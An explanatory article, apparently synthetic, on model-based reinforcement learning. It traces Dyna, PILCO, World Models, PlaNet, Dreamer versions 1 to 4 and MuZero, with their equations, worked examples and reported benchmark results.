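# Model-based reinforcement learning from Dyna to Dreamer and MuZero

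## Learning a model and planning with it in Dyna and PILCO

Model-based reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent learns to predict how its environment responds to actions, then uses those predictions to choose actions or to train its policy. The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a maze, a video game or a robot's joints. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, which is hard mainly because the reward for a good action may come many steps later.

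A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less: a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its size, where the discount γ is a number a little below 1. Many methods keep a value for each state and action together, Q(s, a), meaning the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, improves these estimates one transition at a time. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, the update is

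Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

where the maximum runs over every action b open to the agent in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. At α = 1 the new estimate simply replaces the old.

Q-learning on its own is model-free, meaning that it learns values from real experience without using a learned model to plan or generate experience. It can still store real transitions and reuse them for later updates, which is called experience replay. A model, which may be given or learned, predicts the reward and next state from a state and an action. An agent with a model can plan, which here means using more computation, but no new experience, to improve its predictions or behaviour. Background planning improves the stored policy or values between actions. Decision-time planning starts from the current state and chooses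 the next action, as a chess program does when it searches from the position on the board.

The usual argument for learning a model is that it improves sample efficiency, which is how well an agent performs after a fixed amount of real interaction with its environment. Real interaction can be harder to get than computation. In *PILCO* (2011), Deisenroth and Rasmussen noted that learning even mountain-car, one of the simplest test problems, often took tens of trials and sometimes thousands, and that a cheap robot wears out long before that.

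### Dyna

Richard Sutton proposed Dyna in 1990, while at GTE Laboratories. The idea is to apply one learning rule to two streams of experience, the real stream and an imagined one that the model generates. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described two versions. Dyna-AHC keeps separate tables for the policy and for the values of states (AHC stands for adaptive heuristic critic, an earlier learning method of Sutton's). Dyna-Q keeps only the Q-values. For an environment small enough to list in a table, the loop of Dyna-Q runs as follows:

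1. In the current state s, choose an action a, usually the one with the highest Q-value, and take it. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Apply the Q-learning update to this real transition.
3. Write r and s′ into the model's entry for s and a.
4. Repeat k times: pick a state and an action at random, look up the reward and next state that the model predicts for them, and apply the same Q-learning update.

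With k = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. The model predicts only one step ahead, so the agent never searches through long sequences of moves. Sutton argued that many one-step updates, each using values computed by earlier ones, eventually reach the same answer as a deep search, and that the agent can interrupt them at any time to act.

An example is Sutton's test maze, a 6-by-9 grid with a start, a goal and some barrier cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a move would take it into a barrier or off the grid. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other move. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start for another trial. The shortest route takes 14 steps.

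If α = 1, γ = 0.95, and every Q-value starts at zero, the agent has nothing to guide it on the first trial. Each move gives no reward and leads to a cell whose value is still zero, so the updates change nothing until the agent happens to step into the goal. That last move now has the value 1, and every other value is still zero when the trial ends. Without a model, the second trial gives the value 0.95 to the move before it, the third gives 0.9025 to the move before that, and it takes about fourteen trials for nonzero values to reach the start.

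With a model, this happens without the agent walking the route again. Sooner or later a random draw picks the move into the cell beside the goal, and the update sets that move's value to 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. A later draw picks a move into the cell where that move starts and sets its value to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and so on backwards. The move fourteen steps from the goal ends at 0.95 to the power 13, or about 0.51. With these values, the agent reaches the goal by the shortest route if it takes the highest-valued move in every cell.

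Most of the draws are wasted, because most of them pick a move between two cells that both still have value zero. A 54-cell grid has at most 216 pairs of cell and action, so any particular pair comes up about once in 216 draws. Carrying the value back along one given route takes thirteen such hits in the right order, roughly 2,800 draws. At k = 100 that is 28 real steps, and at k = 10 it is 280. (Prioritized sweeping, a refinement from the early 1990s, cuts the waste by working backwards from states whose values have just changed.)

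Sutton ran the maze with Dyna-AHC at k = 0, 10 and 100, averaging 100 runs for each. The path from start to goal shortened in all three cases, but much faster with planning, and at k = 100 the agent generally found and followed the optimal path by its fourth trial. Planning helped because it built up the policy sooner. Halfway through the second trial, the agent without planning had a preferred action only in the cell next to the goal, while the agent with k = 100 had a policy over a large part of the maze.

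Two features of this comparison favor planning. First, the k = 0 learner passes value back only one step per trial, while some model-free methods pass it back over many steps at once. Second, the maze is deterministic, so the model's table holds little that a list of past transitions would not. The later argument that replay can replace a model starts from this second point.

### When the world changes

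The maze above never changes, so the table is never wrong. Sutton ran two more experiments, both with k = 10, to see what happens when the table is wrong. He compared Dyna-AHC, plain Dyna-Q, and Dyna-Q+, which adds an exploration bonus.

In the blocking experiment, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path. Sutton then closed that path, opened a longer one elsewhere, and let them run for 2,000 more steps. Over 50 runs, Dyna-AHC received almost no reward after the change, while both versions of Dyna-Q reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. The model's error was optimistic, since it predicted an opening where there was now a barrier. Such errors tend to get corrected because the policy sends the agent straight to the predicted opening, the failed move overwrites the table entry, and further planning lowers the values of the moves that led there.

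The shortcut experiment made the opposite change. After the agents had spent 3,000 steps learning a long path, Sutton opened a shorter one and left the long one in place. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other two agents' tables still contained a barrier where the opening now was, so each planning update that used that entry favored the long path. The rewards they collected never contradicted the model, so they had no reason to explore near the opening. More planning would not have helped, because it would have relied on the same outdated entry.

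Dyna-Q+ addresses this by adding ε√n to the reward in each update, where ε is a small constant and n is the number of time steps since the agent last tried that action in that state. An action untried for 2,500 steps gets a bonus fifty times that of one tried a step ago. Because the planning updates include this bonus, it spreads backwards through the maze as the goal reward does, and it can lead the agent along a whole route to a place it has not checked lately. In his Dyna-Q experiments, Sutton also let the planner sample actions the agent had never tried, initially assuming that they gave no reward and left the state unchanged.

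During the first 3,000 steps of the shortcut experiment, the bonus made Dyna-Q+ keep leaving the best path to re-test old moves, so it collected reward at a slightly lower rate than it could have. Sutton expected Dyna-Q+ to eventually do worse than plain Dyna-Q in a world that never changes.

### Model bias

Sutton acknowledged that these results were limited to small mazes, with everything stored in tables and an agent that always knows exactly which state it is in. A table is useful because it contains no predictions about cells the agent has never visited, so its entries are only ever correct, out of date or missing. But as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, Dyna typically generates transitions only from states the agent has visited, so planning does little to prepare it for unfamiliar ones.

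A table doesn't work for a robot. Angles and speeds vary continuously, so the agent practically never returns to exactly the same state, and the model has to be a function fitted to the data. Such a function gives a prediction everywhere, even where there was no data nearby. When an agent has seen only a handful of transitions, many different curves fit them, and these curves agree close to the data but differ greatly away from it. If a method picks one curve and plans with it, within a few steps it will reach a region where its predictions are essentially arbitrary, and nothing indicates that they are guesses. Model bias is the error that enters a policy when planning treats an inaccurate model as if it were correct. Deisenroth and Rasmussen made this problem the starting point of PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control), and named model bias as one reason why few people used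 model-based methods for learning from scratch.

Planning tends to exploit such errors because it favours actions with high predicted reward, including those whose reward the model overestimates. This problem persists with larger models. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner for a simulated robot arm, trained inside a neural world model (a learned network that can predict many steps ahead). The planner came to rely on grasps that missed the cube, because the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The remedy was to run Dyna's loop on a larger scale by deploying the planner, collecting its failures, refitting the model on them and training the planner again. On the harder of two settings, one round raised the score from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model, and two rounds raised it from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper leaves open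 when the problem will come back.

### PILCO

PILCO deals with model bias by averaging over all the functions that plausibly fit the data. It models each dimension of the state with a separate Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a bell curve, with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. The bell curve is narrow for inputs close to the data and wide for inputs far from it. The input is a state and a control signal (such as the force on a cart), and the output is the change in that dimension of the state over one time step.

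To judge a policy, PILCO has to predict a whole trial, and from the second step onwards the input to the model is itself uncertain. Say the state at some time is a Gaussian cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ. A nonlinear function bends such a cloud into a shape that has no convenient formula. PILCO computes the exact mean and covariance of the bent shape and carries on with a Gaussian that has the same two, a device known as moment matching. The next cloud is then

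μ_next = μ + μ_Δ and Σ_next = Σ + Σ_Δ + C + Cᵀ

where μ_Δ and Σ_Δ are the mean and covariance of the predicted change, and C is the covariance between the state and that change. The variance of the change in each dimension has two parts. One is the spread of the model's mean predictions across the cloud, which would be there even if the model were perfect. The other is the model's own uncertainty, averaged over the cloud, and this is the part that a single fitted curve leaves out.

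PILCO uses a cost that is 0 at the target state and levels off at 1 far away from it, and scores a policy by summing the expected cost of each predicted state distribution over the trial. When the predictions are far from the target, a wide distribution has a lower expected cost than a narrow one, because part of it may reach the low-cost region. The policy therefore favours states the model predicts poorly, and the next trial supplies the missing data. Near the target, a narrow distribution has the lower expected cost, so the policy favours states the model predicts well.

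Every step in this calculation is differentiable, so PILCO can compute the exact gradient of the approximate score with respect to the policy's parameters by applying the chain rule back through the predicted trial. The common alternative is to estimate the gradient from sampled trials, but the noise in that estimate grows quickly with the number of parameters. Once the optimiser converges, the agent runs one new trial with the improved policy, adds the data to the rest, refits the Gaussian processes and starts again. The first data come from random control signals. Like Dyna, PILCO does background planning, but only between trials.

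Deisenroth and Rasmussen reported results for PILCO on three tasks. In the cart-pole task, which they ran on a physical machine, a cart has to swing up a freely hanging pendulum and balance it. The second task uses a two-link pendulum instead, and the third is to keep a simulated unicycle from falling over.

| Task | State dimensions | Policy parameters | Trials | Real experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
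| Cart-pole | 4 | 305 | up to 10 | 17.5 s |
| Cart with double pendulum | 6 | 1,816 | 20–30 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle (simulated) | 12 | 28 | about 20 | about 30 s |

The unicycle figure is low partly because each trial ended when the unicycle fell, and in early trials it fell almost immediately. The finished controller kept it upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

On the cart-pole, Deisenroth and Rasmussen found that PILCO needed at most a tenth of the interaction required by any earlier method that had learned the task from scratch. They took the other figures from published papers, each with its own set-up, and two of those methods had only balanced the pole, which is easier than also swinging it up. Two of the slower methods also learned a model, using conventional neural networks, so having a model cannot fully explain PILCO's advantage.

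A direct test supports the view that the treatment of uncertainty mattered most. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) ran PILCO on a simulated cart-pole with the model's uncertainty removed and nothing else changed. Success fell from 94.52% to 0%. Random control signals almost never bring the pendulum near the upright position, so the model has to extrapolate there. Without its variance, the predicted trials were arbitrary and the gradients vanished. Underestimating the variance also reduced success. An approximation that needs less computation but tends to underestimate the variance solved the task in about 83% of runs, against about 95% with moment matching.

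PILCO treats the model's error as fresh noise at every step, but a wrong model is wrong in the same direction each time, so the predicted state distributions can be too narrow. Deisenroth and Rasmussen argued that moment matching usually offsets this by overestimating uncertainty. Learning also stalls if the predicted distributions never reach the target region, because the gradient is then zero.

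### Where PILCO stops

The computation that moment matching requires is the first obstacle to using PILCO on larger problems. For one predicted time step, it grows as n²E²D, where n is the number of data points, E the number of dimensions the model predicts and D the number it takes as input. Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximation after 300 data points, which is half a minute of experience at ten control signals a second. With 100,000 transitions, each predicted step would take about 110,000 times as much computation as with 300. Predicting images would increase the computation even more, because a 64 by 64 greyscale image has 4,096 dimensions. Compared with the cart-pole, where E = 4 and D = 5, that multiplies the computation by more than 800 million.

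Compressing images before passing them to PILCO does not necessarily help. *Data-Efficient Learning of Feedback Policies from Image Pixels using Deep Dynamical Models* (2015) tested PILCO on a simple pendulum. With the true angle and speed as its state, PILCO reached the target after two trials in one experiment and three in the other. With two numbers that a neural network had extracted from pictures of the pendulum, it learned nothing useful. The network was trained only to reconstruct the pictures, so it could assign very different numbers to similar pictures, turning a smooth swing into a zigzag that the Gaussian process could not model. PILCO did once learn from a camera, when Deisenroth and colleagues used it to make a $370 robot arm stack foam blocks after about 50 seconds of experience per controller, but separate tracking software had already reduced the picture to the block's three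 coordinates.

*SafePILCO* (2020) lists PILCO's assumptions: a fully observed state, a known reward function, smooth dynamics, and predictions with a single peak. Contact breaks the smoothness assumption because the motion changes abruptly when a hand touches an object.

Within these limits the approach is still competitive. Its descendant MC-PILCO keeps the Gaussian processes but replaces moment matching with many sampled trajectories. Turcato, Calì and colleagues (2025), in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, entered it in a contest to swing up and balance a double pendulum with only one motor, after winning the two previous editions. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) reports a more mixed result for the second of those editions, on real hardware: MC-PILCO won with the motor at the elbow, and a model-free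 method, AR-EAPO, won with the motor at the shoulder. For the third edition, Turcato and colleagues trained on 20 episodes for each motor position and scored 0.468 and 0.292 in simulation, against less than 0.1 for a standard controller on both. They built the known equations of the pendulum into the model and used the Gaussian processes to correct them. Even with a state of only four numbers, they had to discard part of the data to keep the computation manageable.

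*World Models* (2018) described Gaussian processes as difficult to scale to long histories of high-dimensional observations, and used neural networks to learn from raw video frames.

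## Learned simulators in World Models, PlaNet and Dreamer

The World Models, PlaNet and Dreamer systems each learn a world model, a neural network that can predict many steps ahead. They train it mainly by reconstructing observations. A network compresses each image into a vector, called the latent state, and is penalised for errors in rebuilding the image from that vector. This provides a training signal at every time step, even in games where the reward stays at zero for minutes.

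A world model takes an action as input at each step, so an agent can use it to compare turning left with turning right. A video generator also predicts images, but one that takes no actions as input can only continue a scene in a way that resembles its training videos. To stand in for the environment, a world model must also predict the reward and whether the episode (one run of the task) has ended. *DreamTest* (2026) includes both predictions in its definition of a world model.

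### A controller trained inside the model

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's system in *World Models* has three parts. An encoder compresses each video frame into a vector z, with 32 numbers for a car-racing game and 64 for a shooting game. A recurrent network carries a memory vector h from step to step and predicts the next z from the current z, h and the action. Its prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent distinct outcomes, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire. A controller computes the action as a weighted sum of the numbers in z and h.

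For car racing, the controller has 867 parameters, while the other two parts together have about 4.8 million. Ha and Schmidhuber trained those two parts on 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained the controller with an evolution strategy, which tries many variants and moves the search towards those with the highest total score.

The car-racing agent averaged 906 ± 21 over 100 random tracks, above the 900 needed to solve the game. The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 838 ± 11. With z alone, the agent averaged 632 ± 251 and wobbled off the track at sharp corners. But Ha and Schmidhuber trained this controller in the real game, so the result is not evidence about learning from imagined experience. The model helped by supplying h, which contains information about what is likely to come next.

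Their second experiment did use imagined experience. In a scenario of VizDoom, a research version of the game Doom, the player must dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber had the recurrent network also predict whether the player dies, then trained the controller entirely inside the model and tested it in the real game. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's samples are. At a low temperature, the model nearly always produces its most likely outcome.

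| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller almost always survived to the end inside the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, this was partly because the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn from. In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber also saw the controller exploit model errors by moving in ways that kept the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller had access to h, the model's memory, which made these movements easier to find.

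More randomness makes these tricks unreliable, so the controller has to learn to dodge. At a temperature of 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the imagined one. At 1.30, the imagined game was too hard for the controller to learn much from it. Finding the best temperature still required playing the real game, since each score in the last column is an average over 100 real episodes.

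Temperature is also a cruder remedy for model bias than PILCO's, because it adds randomness everywhere, not only where data are scarce. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to detect when imagined experience is untrustworthy, and tests it on Dreamer 3 and three other world models. In one test, a sealed door in a maze opens after training, much like the shortcut that Sutton's agents missed.

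### The recurrent state-space model

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the encoder before the predictor, so nothing pushed it towards vectors that are easy to predict. PlaNet, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced, trains both together. Its world model is the recurrent state-space model, which Dreamer kept through version 3. The latent state has a deterministic part h, which the network computes exactly, and a random part z, which it samples. With x for the image, a for the action and r for the reward, the components are:

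- memory: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- prediction of z without the image: z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t)
- encoder, which sees the image: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- image decoder: x_t ~ p(x_t | h_t, z_t)
- reward predictor: r_t ~ p(r_t | h_t, z_t)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and the bar | means "given". During training, z comes from the encoder, which uses the recorded images. In imagination there are no recorded images, so z comes from the prediction p(z_t | h_t), and the model runs forward without generating images.

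The loss at each time step is

L_t = −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) + KL[ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ]

The image term amounts to the squared error between the real and rebuilt pixels, and the reward term to the squared error between the real and predicted rewards. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the distribution the encoder infers from the image with the one the model predicts without that image. Reducing it makes the prediction more accurate and also discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable details.

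A purely random state has difficulty retaining information, because the information has to survive a new draw at every step. In one of PlaNet's test tasks, for example, the model has to keep track of a cart that can roll out of the camera's view. A purely deterministic state retains information well but represents only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. Hafner and colleagues compared all three designs on six simulated control tasks. Both parts helped on every task, and without the random part the agent did not learn at all.

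### Searching with PlaNet, practising with Dreamer

PlaNet stores no policy. It does decision-time planning, searching for a good sequence of actions before each move:

1. Sample 1,000 sequences of 12 actions from a bell curve.
2. Run each sequence through the model and add up the predicted rewards.
3. Fit a new bell curve to the 100 best sequences, and repeat from step 1, for ten rounds in all.
4. Take the first action of the final average, observe the result, and start again.

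This comes to 120,000 predicted steps for each decision. To measure how much the model's errors lowered PlaNet's scores, Hafner and colleagues ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the model. After 1,000 episodes of learning, PlaNet scored 951 on a walking task, compared with 994 with the simulator, and 662 on a running task, compared with 656. PlaNet fell furthest short on a task where an arm reaches for a target, scoring 832 compared with 964.

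The search itself has two weaknesses. It ignores any reward more than 12 decisions away, and it throws away its work after each move. In version 1 of Dreamer, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, kept PlaNet's world model and replaced the search with two more networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value of a latent state. Dreamer repeats this loop:

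1. Draw recorded sequences from memory and update the world model on them.
2. From each latent state in those sequences, imagine a short trajectory, with the actor choosing the actions.
3. Train the critic to predict the returns (the discounted sums of reward) in these trajectories, and train the actor to raise them.
4. Act in the real environment with the actor, and store what happens.

Dreamer does background planning, as Dyna does, but each imagined sequence runs for many steps, and the critic estimates the rewards that come after it ends. The first version of Dreamer improved its actor by applying the chain rule back through the predicted steps, much as PILCO improves its policy. After five million real steps on each of 20 control tasks, it had an average score of 823, compared with 332 for PlaNet.

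### Versions 2 and 3

In version 2, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) replaced the bell curves in the random part of the latent state with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each. This raised scores on 42 of 55 Atari games. They did not know why, but one of their guesses was that categories suit abrupt changes, such as entering a new room. They also weighted the KL term so that the model's prediction moves towards the encoder's output faster than the encoder's output moves towards the prediction. For Atari, they stopped sending gradients through the model and instead trained the actor to make an imagined action more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate. Over 200 million frames of a game, version 2 learned from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs it received.

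DreamerV2 reached human-level performance on the Atari benchmark overall but did badly at Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suggested that the cause was reconstruction, because the ball fills only one pixel of a 64 by 64 image and leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error. Some later variants drop reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), for example, trains the model to predict its own internal representation instead.

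The aim of version 3 was a single set of settings that works on every task. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, used it unchanged on more than 150 tasks. The main obstacle was scale, since rewards and inputs can be a thousand times larger in one task than in another. Version 3 therefore predicts many quantities after passing them through

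symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1,000 into about 6.9 and leaves 0.1 almost unchanged. It also divides large returns by their typical range before training the actor. In the world model's loss, the KL term becomes two terms. One trains only the expectation and has weight 1, and the other trains only the encoder and has weight 0.1. Both switch off once the divergence is below a small threshold, so that the model does not make its states easy to predict by emptying them of information.

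The imagined trajectories in version 3 are 16 steps long. To estimate the return from each step, Dreamer uses the λ-return, which it computes backwards from the last step T. In version 2's indexing, this is

R_t = r_t + γ c_t ( (1 − λ) v_{t+1} + λ R_{t+1} ), with R_T = v_T

where v is the critic's estimate and c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. At λ = 0 the estimate relies on one predicted reward and the critic's value for the next state. At λ = 1 it uses all the predicted rewards and consults the critic only at the end. Version 2 set λ to 0.95. Over 16 steps, that puts about half of the critic's total weight on the last state and spreads the rest over the earlier ones.

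Minecraft shows how much depends on the critic. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so an imagined trajectory of 16 steps covers 0.8 seconds, while an experienced player needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic therefore has to propagate value back from the diamond over many updates, as Q-values spread back from the goal in Sutton's maze.

Each Minecraft episode takes place in a new random world and lasts until the player dies or 30 minutes pass. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with wood. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that every agent trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, using one GPU for nine days and no human examples. The result appeared in Nature in April 2025. An agent counted as successful if it found a diamond at some point in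 training, even if it didn't find one in most episodes. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* describes the nine days as continuous play, but 100 million steps are about 1,400 hours of game time, or 58 days.

The controls were also easier than a human player's. The agent could craft an item with a single abstract action. Hafner and colleagues also adopted a block-breaking setting from earlier work, because a policy that samples its actions at random rarely holds a key down long enough.

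### Dreamer 4

A robot cannot easily practise for 1,400 hours with a half-trained policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) presented Dreamer 4, which learns without interacting with the environment. Its dataset is 2,541 hours of Minecraft gameplay, with mouse and keyboard actions, that OpenAI recorded from paid players. Hafner et al. held back a tenth of it for evaluation.

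Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which uses a window of past frames instead of one memory vector. It predicts each frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. Such models often need 64 passes per frame, but Hafner and colleagues trained theirs to take larger steps, so four are enough. The model has 2 billion parameters and generates 21 frames a second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game runs.

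Training has three phases:

1. **Pretraining.** One transformer learns to compress video frames, and another learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier ones and the actions.
2. **Agent finetuning.** The model gets a task as an extra input, such as mining iron ore, and learns to output the players' actions and the reward. Copying recorded actions in this way is called behavioural cloning.
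3. **Imagination training.** The transformer stays fixed while the policy practises on imagined sequences that start from recorded situations.

Two choices limit the damage from model errors. In phase 3, the loss penalises the policy for moving far from the cloned policy, which keeps it near situations in the model's training data. In phase 2, half of the training clips show a player completing a task, but the frame-prediction loss excludes those clips because training on them might make the model predict success too often.

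Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, to copy the players. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | Cloning from scratch | Cloning with Gemma 3 | Cloning with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
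| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

The last two columns differ only in phase 3, so comparing them isolates the effect of imagined practice. For the stone pickaxe, this practice added almost nothing, and nearly all of the gain over cloning from scratch came from pretraining on video. For the iron pickaxe, it raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and shortened the average time from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Of the four agents, only Dreamer 4 found diamonds. It did so in seven episodes (0.7%), which is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

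The 0.7% does not show a decline from version 3, because the two agents had different tasks. Version 3 saw 64 by 64 images and a list of its inventory, used the simplified controls, and could practice in the game. Dreamer 4 saw only images, at 360 by 640, had to craft items by moving a mouse through the game's menus, and could not test its policy in the game before the evaluation. But it had human play to copy and a fixed list of 25 subtasks that set the order of its steps.

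The model has only 9.6 seconds of context, and inventory contents sometimes blur or change. A person playing inside it with mouse and keyboard could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier Minecraft model that Hafner and colleagues tested.

Dreamer 4 also brings world models closer to video generators by learning mostly from video without recorded actions. Such video is much easier to collect than video with actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but gave it the actions for only 100 hours. On a scale where 0% is a model trained with no actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, its predictions scored 85% on one measure of image similarity and 100% on another.

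### Robots and testing

Hafner and colleagues also trained the Dreamer 4 world model on 180 hours of robot video. People could steer the arm in the model's predicted video to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This tested the model's predictions but not a policy on a real robot. *DreamerNav*, from September 2025, applies world models to indoor robot navigation among moving objects.

*DreamAvoid* (2026) uses a learned video model to predict failures at critical moments while a robot is working. Predicting 13 frames takes about two seconds on one consumer GPU, which is too slow to repeat before every movement. *DreamTest* makes its predictions before deployment. It adapts the recurrent state-space model to predict how a trained agent would behave from a given starting configuration and whether it would fail, so that testers can look for dangerous cases without running each one in the real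 environment.

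## MuZero and models that predict only what planning needs

A model trained to reconstruct images, like Dreamer's, has to store details that don't affect the reward. MuZero learns a model that does not predict observations. MuZero extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, so it did not need to learn a model.

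During search, AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced all three uses with a learned network. MuZero still receives the legal moves for the real position on the board, but not for later positions in its search. There it learns to give illegal moves a low probability, because they never occur in the games it trains on. Its search can also run past the end of a game, so training teaches the network to keep predicting the final result. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) found that in the board game Gomoku, these predictions stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game ended.

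### Choosing a move

MuZero's model has three parts, where k counts imagined steps:

- representation: s^0 = h(o_1, …, o_t) turns the observations so far into a latent state
- dynamics: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k) takes a latent state and an action and gives the reward and the next latent state
- prediction: p^k, v^k = f(s^k) gives a probability for each action, called the policy prior, and the value of the state

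In Go, h receives the last eight board positions. In Atari it receives the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. To make one move, MuZero goes through four steps:

1. **Encode.** Compute s^0 from the observations.
2. **Search.** Build a tree of imagined futures from s^0, using 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation follows the tree down to an action it has not yet tried, runs g and f once to add a new state there, and uses the new value and the rewards along the way to update the average value of every action on the path.
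3. **Act.** Pick an action at random, favouring those that the search visited most.
4. **Store.** Save the observation, action and reward, along with the visit counts and the search's estimate of the value.

The procedure in step 2 is Monte Carlo tree search. At each state in the tree, it takes the action with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is its prior probability, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all the actions in that state. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with N, reaching about 1.29 after 800 visits. The first part of the score favours actions that have turned out well, and the second favours actions with a high prior and few visits.

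Suppose a state has had 10 visits. Action A has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.8 and 8 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3.16 / 9, or about 0.85. Action B has a value of 0.6, a prior of 0.2 and 2 visits, so it scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3.16 / 3, or about 0.86, and the search tries B next. If B's value stays at 0.6, its score then drops to 0.81 while A's rises to 0.87, and the search goes back to A.

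These scores assume values between 0 and 1, but Atari game scores aren't limited to that range, so MuZero rescales Q using the smallest and largest values in the current tree. To choose an action, it raises each action's visit count to the power 1/T and samples in proportion to the results. If A has 8 visits and the other action has 2, A has an 80% chance of being chosen at T = 1, the setting early in Atari training, and a 99.6% chance at T = 0.25, the setting at the end.

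### Training and Reanalyze

For training, MuZero picks a stored position and runs the model forward K = 5 steps, using the actions it really took in that game. The loss is

l_t = Σ_{k=0…K} [ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ] + c‖θ‖²

Each l inside the brackets measures the gap between a target and a prediction, and the last term (with its own constant c) discourages large network weights θ. The target u is the real reward, and π is each action's share of the search visits at that step. In a board game, z is the final result. In Atari, z is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's value estimate for the state after them. No term compares a latent state with an image, or with the latent state that h would compute from the real next observation.

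The policy term lets MuZero improve on itself. Because the search looks ahead, it usually produces a better policy than the prior it started from. Training moves the prior towards that policy, and the next search starts from the updated prior.

Stored search results become outdated as the network improves. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze addresses this with a form of background planning. It reruns the search on old positions with the latest network and uses the new result as the policy target in 80% of updates. It also trains on each stored state about 20 times as often as the original MuZero does.

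### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it played slightly better, while using a smaller network for each position in the search. Schrittwieser and colleagues scored Atari play on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, and took the median over 57 games.

| Agent | Learned model | Frames per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
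| R2D2 | no | 37.5 billion | 1920.6% |
| MuZero | yes | 20 billion | 2041.1% |
| Rainbow | no | 200 million | 231.1% |
| LASER | no | 200 million | 431% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | yes | 200 million | 731.1% |

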